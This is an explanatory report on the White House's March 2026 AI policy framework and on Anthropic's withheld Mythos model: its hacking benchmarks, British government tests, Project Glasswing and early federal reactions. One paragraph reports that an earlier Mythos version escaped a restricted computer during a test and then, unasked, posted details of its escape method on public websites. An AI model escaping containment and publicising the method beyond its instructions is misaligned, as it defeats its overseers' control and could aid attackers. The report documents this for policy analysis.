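# Anthropic's Mythos announcement and the White House's light-touch AI framework of March 2026

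## What did the March 2026 framework ask for?

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national AI law that would place few new duties on developers and override many state rules. Eighteen days later, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. Over the following months, the administration moved toward reviewing the strongest models before release and deciding who could use them. How much of that change did Mythos cause?

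The White House's four-page *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the March framework, is the best record of what the administration wanted before the Mythos announcement. It makes 27 recommendations across seven policy areas, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026), which reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and David Sacks, the president's special advisor for AI and crypto, prepared it.

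People usually call the approach "light-touch," meaning regulation that creates no new AI regulator, adds few new duties, and relies on existing agencies and industry standards. The White House did not use that phrase in the March framework, writing "minimally burdensome" instead. MeriTalk's *White House Unveils National AI Policy Framework* (2026), a trade-press report, used "light-touch" on the day of the framework's release.

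### Orders, statutes and recommendations

A statute is a law that Congress passes and, normally, the president signs. It binds companies and states until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It has legal force only where the Constitution or an existing statute authorizes the president to act, and the next president can cancel it on taking office.

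The March framework is a list of recommendations to Congress, which have no legal force. Analysts at CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, stressed that it is non-binding and gives the executive branch no instructions. *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026), published by the privacy group EPIC on the day the framework was released, also noted that the framework alone changed no federal or state law.

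The White House needed Congress because a president cannot override a state's AI law by executive order alone. Under the rule of preemption, valid federal law overrides state law on the same matter. Congress can preempt state laws by statute, and agencies can sometimes do so through regulations that a statute authorizes.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Only a few companies build them, so a rule on frontier models can leave almost every other AI business unaffected.

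### From Biden's order to the order on state laws

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report to the government under the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets presidents direct industry for national defense (White House, 2023). Companies had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers probe a model for dangerous abilities and weaknesses. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, those reports had to include any tests the company had run on a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities and develop exploits, the tools that take advantage of them. Anthropic later held Mythos back because of this ability. Section 4.2 required disclosure but gave the government no power to stop a release.

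President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of dozens that he canceled at once in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Three days later, in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." Trump also told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan within 180 days. (Some of the reporting and testing ideas came back: the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* noted that certain tasks in the executive order of June 2026 resemble tasks in Biden's.)

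The AI Action Plan followed on July 23, 2025. Much of it concerned removing regulation, building data centers and exporting American technology, but the text, reproduced in a public policy database as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), also had a section on national security risks in frontier models. In that section, the administration wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future," and named cyberattacks as its first example. It wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that was formerly the AI Safety Institute, to evaluate frontier systems in partnership with their developers. In a passage on open and closed models, the administration described the decision "whether and how to release" a model as fundamentally the developer's.

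So the administration had identified the danger nine months before Mythos and assigned an agency to study it, but had not proposed that the agency's findings should delay a release.

On state laws the plan was fairly mild. Congress had just considered a moratorium on states enforcing their own AI rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip it from a budget bill. The administration now proposed to steer federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" rules while leaving states free to pass "prudent laws." In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) welcomed this retreat from the moratorium and ranked the section on frontier evaluations as the most exciting part of the plan. Bullock doubted that the funding threat would have much effect, since it was hard to find any significant AI-related federal money going to states.

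The mildness did not last. By December 2025 Congress had failed at least twice to pass a moratorium, and on December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Trump could not void state laws by order, so the order set agencies to work around the edges:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
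- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on it were to lose access to part of a federal broadband fund.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

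In section 8, Trump told Sacks and Kratsios to draft a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal policy. He told them not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state AI laws on child safety, data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or a state's own purchase and use of AI. The March framework is the product of that instruction.

### The seven parts

Most of the March framework has little to do with frontier models. Its seven parts cover the following ground.

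| Part | Main requests to Congress |
|---|---|
| I. Children and parents | Parental controls over privacy, screen time and accounts; age checks for AI services likely to attract minors; features that reduce sexual exploitation and self-harm |
| II. Communities | No rise in household electricity costs from new data centers; faster permits for on-site power; action against AI scams; aid to small businesses; capacity in national-security agencies to understand frontier models |
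| III. Intellectual property | No interference while courts decide whether training on copyrighted work is lawful; possible collective licensing; possible protection against unauthorized digital replicas of a person |
| IV. Free speech | Limits on federal pressure over content, and a way for Americans to seek redress |
| V. Innovation | Regulatory sandboxes; federal datasets in AI-ready form; no new AI regulator |
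| VI. Workforce | AI training in existing education and job programs; studies of how AI changes tasks; support for land-grant institutions |
| VII. State laws | One national standard that preempts burdensome state AI laws |

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) presented the first six parts as objectives and argued for the seventh separately, as the condition on which the others depended. The administration wrote that the framework "can succeed only if it is applied uniformly across the United States." It hoped to turn the framework into a bill "in the coming months." The law firm Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* gave the target as the end of the year.

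### Who would regulate AI

The light touch rests on one recommendation in part V and a handful in part VII.

In part V of the framework, the White House wrote that Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI." A rulemaking body is an agency that can issue binding regulations, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. The White House asked Congress to support "sector-specific AI applications" through existing regulators with subject expertise and through industry-led standards. The law firm Freshfields, in *White House publishes AI legislative framework to preempt state AI regulation*, gave the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission as examples of such regulators.

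This division works for many products. Medical device regulators can oversee an AI system that reads X-rays, and the securities regulator can oversee one that trades shares. It works less well for a frontier model. A general-purpose model that can find flaws in the software of hospitals, banks and power companies doesn't belong to any one sector, and each sector's regulator sees only the applications that reach it. The White House did not name an agency to look at the model itself.

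In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which set up an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services to regulate how large developers deploy frontier models. *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, contrasted the law with part V of the framework.

Part VII concerns laws like New York's. The White House asked for a single "minimally burdensome" standard for the whole country, which would override state rules on AI that impose "undue burdens." It did not define an undue burden, but it named three things that states should not do.

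First, the White House said states should not regulate AI development at all, calling it "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications." That is a reasonable argument for federal rules, since people in all fifty states use a model trained in one. But the framework contains no federal rule on development to replace the state ones. CSET also noted this gap and inferred that the administration would prefer Congress to bar states from regulating development and pass no rules of its own.

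States should also not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful to do without AI. CSET's analysts could not tell how broadly this would apply. It might protect an employer that uses AI to screen job applicants, or a hospital that uses it to make decisions about care. Or it might be aimed at safety restrictions that apply only to AI, such as a requirement that models refuse harmful requests.

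Finally, the framework recommended that states not penalize developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. If a criminal used a commercial model to break into a company's network, the state could prosecute the criminal but could not fine the developer. The recommendation does not address federal penalties, and it is unclear whether "penalize" would cover a private suit for damages under state law. The stakes are modest for an ordinary chatbot but rise with the damage a user can do with the model. Under the framework, a developer deciding whether to sell a model with strong hacking abilities would have had less to fear from state law.

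The states would keep a good deal:

- general laws that apply to everyone, including developers and users of AI, such as those that protect children, prevent fraud and protect consumers;
- zoning powers over where data centers and other AI infrastructure go;
- rules on the state's own use of AI, for example in policing and public schools.

The first item fits awkwardly with the ban on third-party penalties. A state could enforce its consumer-protection law against a developer that deceived its customers, but it is unclear whether the state could also do so when customers used the developer's tools to deceive others. Congress would have had to settle that when drafting the legislation.

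### What the text contained on frontier models

The White House addressed frontier risk in one of the framework's 27 recommendations, the fourth item in part II, between items on scams against the elderly and grants to small businesses. It asked Congress to ensure that national-security agencies have "sufficient technical capacity to understand frontier AI model capabilities" and the security questions these raise. It also wanted the agencies to plan for potential concerns in consultation with developers.

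This is a request for expertise and planning. It would not have required developers to test a model, show it to the government, meet any condition before releasing it, or report a serious incident afterwards. Part V does mention "testing environments", but these are meant to help companies build products, as are regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator relaxes some rules so that firms can try things out.

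CAISI does not appear in the document. Little can be inferred from this, because the March framework was addressed to Congress, and the administration could go on testing models with willing developers under the Action Plan without a new statute. The omission does show that in March the White House was not seeking a legal basis for testing, either to make it compulsory or to put CAISI's role into law. CSET judged that frontier risks were "not a major focus," consistent with the administration's earlier positions, and that the capacity item was among those that could win bipartisan support.

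Part IV asked for limits on the government's power over speech, but it did not promise that the government would stay out of decisions about releasing models. The White House asked Congress to stop the federal government from coercing technology providers, including AI companies, "to ban, compel, or alter content based on partisan or ideological agendas." It also wanted Americans to have a way to seek redress when an agency tries to censor expression on an AI platform or dictate the information it provides. The first request covers only coercion with a partisan or ideological motive, and an official who asked a company to delay a model because it could break into banks would not obviously have one. The redress request has no such limit and could reach further, though it also concerns speech.

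Part IV, on government coercion over speech, drew more comment for its timing than for its wording. Weeks earlier, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Reason wrote that officials had tried to compel certain outputs from the company and punished it when it refused, and called the new concern about coercion "rather ironic." EPIC read part IV as a way to ensure that AI companies carry conservative viewpoints. CSET suggested that the administration may have wanted to protect its policy on bias in AI from a future president. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, welcomed part IV and agreed that Congress should protect both developers and users from government coercion over speech.

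### Reactions before April 7

Supporters mostly praised the prospect of a single set of rules. Neil Bradley, chief policy officer of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, said in *U.S. Chamber Lauds Unified National Framework Governing AI* (2026) that the framework would "prevent a 50-state patchwork" and bring clarity after years of confusion. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that it reflected a "try-first" approach to AI, whereas a rival draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, reflected a "regulate-first" one. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called it a "serious framework" and a continuation of Trump's belief in removing barriers. House Speaker Mike Johnson and other Republican leaders promised to work with Democrats on a bill, a hope Reason called "more aspirational than realistic."

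The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) gave more conditional support. It argued that after the fight over the moratorium, a consensus had formed that there should be no preemption without a national framework. It added that nobody had agreed on what the framework should contain, and that the White House had now begun to specify this.

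Critics thought the framework left too much out. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems." Ruth Whittaker, technology policy director at the center-left think tank Third Way, complained in *Statement on the White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it set out no enforceable standards or clear accountability measures. Winters (2026), in *Quick React*, a commentary from the Consumer Federation of America, was glad to see some concern about scams and children's data but thought the framework's position on preemption outweighed it. Lee (2026), in the Bloomberg column *The White House's AI Plan Is Anything But*, described a plan for AI companies "to carry on with business as usual," with only the states in their way.

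The debate over the framework was mainly about children, copyright, electricity bills and the powers of the states. On April 3, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made the objection closest to the problem that Mythos would raise. In *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities*, Carson (2026) argued that under the framework states could still punish harm after it happened but could no longer require companies to test a model before release. He compared this to letting families sue an airline after a crash while prohibiting anyone from testing the plane before takeoff.

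Carson's example was child safety, and the texts support part of the complaint. In December Trump had promised to spare state *AI* laws on child safety. In March the White House offered to spare only "generally applicable" laws that protect children, which excludes laws written specifically for chatbots. Carson went too far in treating every such law as banned, because the general test in part VII was whether a law imposed an undue burden. The flat statement that states should not regulate AI development is stronger support for the point about testing. If a safety test before release counts as development, no state could have required one. The White House had not asked Congress to require one either.

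## What did Anthropic say Mythos could do, and what did tests show?

Anthropic's claims about Mythos use three terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do something its owner does not want, such as crash or leak private data. An exploit is a working way to use a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about, so they have had no time to fix it.

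Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit are separate skills, and an attacker needs both. Much of the later argument about Mythos arose because people were talking about different skills.

### The leak and the announcement

The public first learned of Mythos by accident. On March 26, six days after the White House released the March framework, *Fortune* reported that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about the model in a publicly searchable data store. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the store held close to 3,000 unpublished files. Anthropic blamed "human error" in setting up its publishing software and confirmed that it was testing the model with a few customers.

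In the draft, Anthropic described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities." It planned to give organizations that defend software early access so they could strengthen their code before attackers had similar tools. It said the rollout would also be slow because the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release.

Anthropic officially announced Mythos Preview on April 7. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said the model had found nearly all of them, and built many related exploits, without human steering. It concluded that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

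The company gave a few examples of flaws that developers had already fixed. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another, 16 years old, was in a line of video-processing code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but when Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can check that it matches the hash.

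This left outsiders with little to examine on the day, but Simon Willison, an independent software developer, checked one example. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), he traced the OpenBSD fix to a public notice dated March 25 and found that the surrounding code was indeed about 27 years old.

### Anthropic's own tests

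On the same day, Anthropic published a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and safety tests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff had been using an early version since February 24, more than three weeks before the White House released the March framework.

The most widely quoted score comes from CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks built from real open-source software. In each task, the model gets a general description of a known vulnerability and has to reproduce it. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Each model had one attempt per task.

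CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce flaws that people have already found and described, so it provides little evidence about the claim that drew the most attention, that Mythos could find thousands of unknown flaws. The gap between Mythos and Opus 4.6 may also be smaller than it first appeared. In a later comparison, the research group Epoch AI used a revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which would roughly halve the gap.

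The gap between models was much larger in another test, in which Anthropic gave them crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked them to turn these into working exploits. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, according to a passage from Anthropic's security blog that Willison quoted. The test was easier than a real attack because Anthropic ran it without some of the browser's main protections. Almost every success also relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

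The system card also describes an incident with an earlier version of the model. A tester told it to try to escape from a restricted computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview was its best-behaved model so far but probably also the one whose misbehavior posed the greatest risk, because rare misbehavior does more damage when a model is more capable.

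### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's main reason for restricting access was Mythos's hacking ability. The skills that help defenders find and fix software flaws also help attackers exploit them. Anthropic argued that if anyone could buy access, attacks could become more frequent and more destructive before defenders had time to repair their software. The company had no safeguards it trusted to block dangerous requests while allowing legitimate security work. It planned to develop them on a less capable model first, and hoped to eventually release Mythos-class models to everyone.

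Neither the law nor Anthropic's own rules required this decision. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic stated that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities. Another developer with the same model could have chosen differently. The Action Plan of July 2025 had described such choices as fundamentally the developer's.

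### Project Glasswing

Anthropic did not lock the model away. Under Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. The announcement named twelve launch partners, one of which was Anthropic itself:

- the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA;
- the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks;
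- the bank JPMorganChase;
- the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits for participants and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (small pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

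Anthropic allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity. Automated monitors looked for signs of misuse, but Anthropic chose not to let them block requests, because blocking would have hindered the defenders. The main protection was therefore limiting who had access to the model.

That protection seems to have failed on the first day. On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on April 7. They had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' summary, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor and had "no evidence" that its own systems were affected. The newsletter Tech Brew (2026)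 wrote that the episode cast doubt on the idea of a limited rollout. Nobody has reported any harm from the access, but it suggests that the security of a model shared with some fifty organizations depends on the security of their suppliers.

Anthropic still expanded the program, adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and health systems (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, June 2, 2026). In October it moved the members into a wider program with three levels of access for security professionals.

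### What the partners found

Anthropic published its first results on May 22, again under the title *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

The figures for open-source software are more useful because outside experts checked some of them. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Six security firms, with some help from Anthropic, assessed 1,752 of these. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. A count based on the model's own ratings therefore considerably overstates the number of dangerous flaws, though at that rate there would still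 be thousands.

Software maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic pointed out that many reports were recent and that its count probably left out some patches. It also conceded that Mythos was adding work to an already overloaded system, which it called a "genuine problem". A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked the company to slow down.

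### The British tests

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran the fullest outside test of the model, using two kinds of exercise. In the first, known as "capture the flag," a model has to break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. No model could complete tasks of that level before April 2025.

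Because capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, the institute also built simulated networks, called cyber ranges, where an attacker must string many steps together as in a real attack. One of them, "The Last Ones," imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. The institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across the ten attempts, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It did not complete the second range, "Cooling Tower," which simulates industrial control equipment.

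Mythos Preview started with access to the network and instructions to attack it. The ranges had no active defenders, and setting off a security alert carried no penalty. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. Epoch AI identifies this version as the one the Glasswing partners received, so the April figures had understated that model's capabilities.

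The institute also tracks how long a task can be, measured by the time it takes a human expert, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend. The estimate is rough at the top end because the test includes only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

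### Epoch AI's review

On June 11, Epoch AI tried to settle the matter by gathering all the public evidence. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), it assesses Mythos's ability to find flaws separately from its ability to exploit them, and reaches a different conclusion for each.

The evidence on exploitation was strong. The researchers combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), at a level they would otherwise have expected around the end of the year.

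They could not say how large the advance in finding flaws was, because they had no good benchmark. Instead, they looked at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 notable organizations had recorded. The number was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also brought a great deal of free computing to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

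Some evidence supported this. The security startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognizing a flaw is easier when someone has already picked out the code that contains it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with other AI tools. When they tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it did notably better than the earlier tools.

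Epoch AI thought the practical benefit for defenders was that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, partly because it could build an exploit to check whether a flaw was real. That saves human time, which was the scarce resource in the open-source results. The review concluded that Mythos was not just hype. If such a model became widely available, developers would have to patch much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

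### The charge of marketing

Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in calling Mythos too dangerous to sell, because the claim also advertised how capable the model was. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accused Anthropic on a podcast of using fear to market the model, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman also had a commercial interest, since OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival.

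Bruce Schneier, a security expert with no such stake, called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus, quoted a skeptic with a similar complaint. The claims seemed "overhyped" to the skeptic because outsiders could not evaluate the model themselves or see how much humans had helped.

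The complaint about secrecy is fair, but Anthropic had a good reason for keeping the flaws private. By convention, researchers keep a new vulnerability private for up to 90 days so that developers can fix it. Publishing thousands of unfixed flaws as proof would have helped the attackers Anthropic was warning about. The public still had to rely on the company's word for most of the flaws, at least for a time.

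Schneier's point about finding flaws is stronger, and Epoch AI's review partly supports it. But his point does not address the claim about exploits, where the evidence for a jump was much better. The danger also did not depend on Mythos being far ahead of other models. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, argued that the model was probably not hype and showed a "threshold effect," in which a further gain in ability has consequences that earlier gains did not. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, took a similar view in *Claude Mythos #3*. He did not see Mythos as a break in the general trend, given its greater size, but thought its hacking skills had become "quite scary."

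Others were less certain. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin answered a charge that his own podcast had been too alarmist, and put himself at "50/50." Willison acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to create buzz, but he expected the caution to prove warranted. He had already been collecting warnings from people with nothing to sell, such as Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux operating system, who said that AI-written security reports had suddenly gone from mostly worthless to "good" and "real."

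Anthropic's announcement could be marketing and Mythos could still be dangerous. Anthropic benefited from the attention, and outsiders could not confirm all of its claims about finding flaws. But the British tests and the exploit benchmarks show an ability that a government had reason to worry about. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an early paper from the think tank IAPS, urged policymakers to treat Mythos, and the trend behind it, as a national security risk.

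### How soon rivals caught up

When Anthropic announced Mythos, it expected other companies to take six to eighteen months to release a model with similar hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close within weeks. At the end of April, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5 had completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos on some of the smaller tasks.

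OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-5.5 to the public with strict limits on hacking requests and gave vetted defenders a version with fewer limits. On June 22 it released a stronger model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to those defenders. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported a CyberGym score of 85.6% for that model, above the 83.8% of Mythos 5, the successor Anthropic had launched earlier that month.

| Model | CyberGym score | Full attacks completed on "The Last Ones" |
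|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.6%, later revised to 74% | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 3 of 10; newer version, 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | 2 of 10; later test, 3 of 10 |
| Mythos 5 | 83.8% | no published result |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | no published result |

The CyberGym column understates Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5. Epoch AI considered the benchmark essentially saturated, because some tasks are too vague to solve reliably and the best models were already near the practical maximum. On Epoch's broader index, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview about seven, a gap of roughly four months of ordinary progress. Many early comparisons that showed the two models performing equally used the weaker version of Mythos Preview.

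Even so, four months is not long, and Anthropic wrote in June that it expected "many other AI companies" to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It added that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. Restricting Mythos alone would gain a government only the time until the next company caught up. In June, when Anthropic was fighting export controls on its newest models, OpenAI could still offer GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* found no clear explanation for the difference.

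To control the ability itself, the government would need rules covering every developer near the frontier, and it would still have little power over those abroad. A delay of a few months could be useful if defenders used it to fix their software. Judging by the 75 patches Anthropic counted in late May, they would need to work much faster.

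## How did the White House first react to Mythos?

In April the administration warned banks about Mythos and looked into getting the model for federal agencies. That effort was awkward because the Pentagon had formally declared Anthropic a risk to national security five weeks before the Mythos announcement. Officials did not begin to talk publicly about vetting every company's new models until early May.

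### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

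On February 24, the day Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, the statute behind Biden's reporting rule, to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

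Hegseth's formal determination of March 3 was narrower. He relied on two statutes that let a defense secretary exclude suppliers who might compromise military systems. Congress wrote the first, section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces, in 2010 out of concern about attacks through global technology suppliers. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems, and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. The federal appeals court in Washington noted in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026) that those contractors could still use Claude for other customers.

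Anthropic had to sue in two places because only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under the 2018 act. In California, Lin suspended Trump's instruction and the section 3252 designation on March 26. On April 8, the day after the Mythos announcement, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, writing that doing so would force the military to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor" during a war. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the decision a "resounding victory for military readiness," according to MeriTalk. The two rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with the rest of the government.

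### Banks, briefings and a memo

Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos before it let anyone outside the company use the model, according to Lin's order.

On April 7 itself, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, confirmed the meeting on Fox News. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two men "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers. Both reports called the meeting urgent, though many of the executives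 were already in Washington for other meetings.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was also holding meetings to prepare for the effects of Mythos and similar systems from other companies, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026).

Meanwhile, agencies were asking whether they could use the model. On April 14 Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), emailed officials at the Cabinet departments. OMB oversees how agencies spend money and buy technology. Barbaccia said it was setting up protections that would allow the departments to begin using Mythos, according to a Bloomberg story in the Miami Herald. He did not promise access or give a date. In the text that Nextgov/FCW saw, he said safeguards were needed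 "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies."

After the email leaked, an OMB spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW on April 17 that "OMB is not giving access to anything to agencies" and that no policy change was under way. This is compatible with Barbaccia's email, which shows that the White House was looking into using Mythos but had not decided to.

Anonymous officials disagreed about Anthropic's motives. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), one said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted the company's models. The Department of Energy, for example, worried about Chinese attacks on the power grid and had little interest in a quarrel over weapons. Another official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and said it was succeeding in using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government."

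On April 17 Amodei met Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, at the White House. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive," and Anthropic described it in similarly warm terms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). When reporters asked Trump about it, he said, "I have no idea," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). If he meant he did not know about the meeting, his staff were running this effort without much involvement from him.

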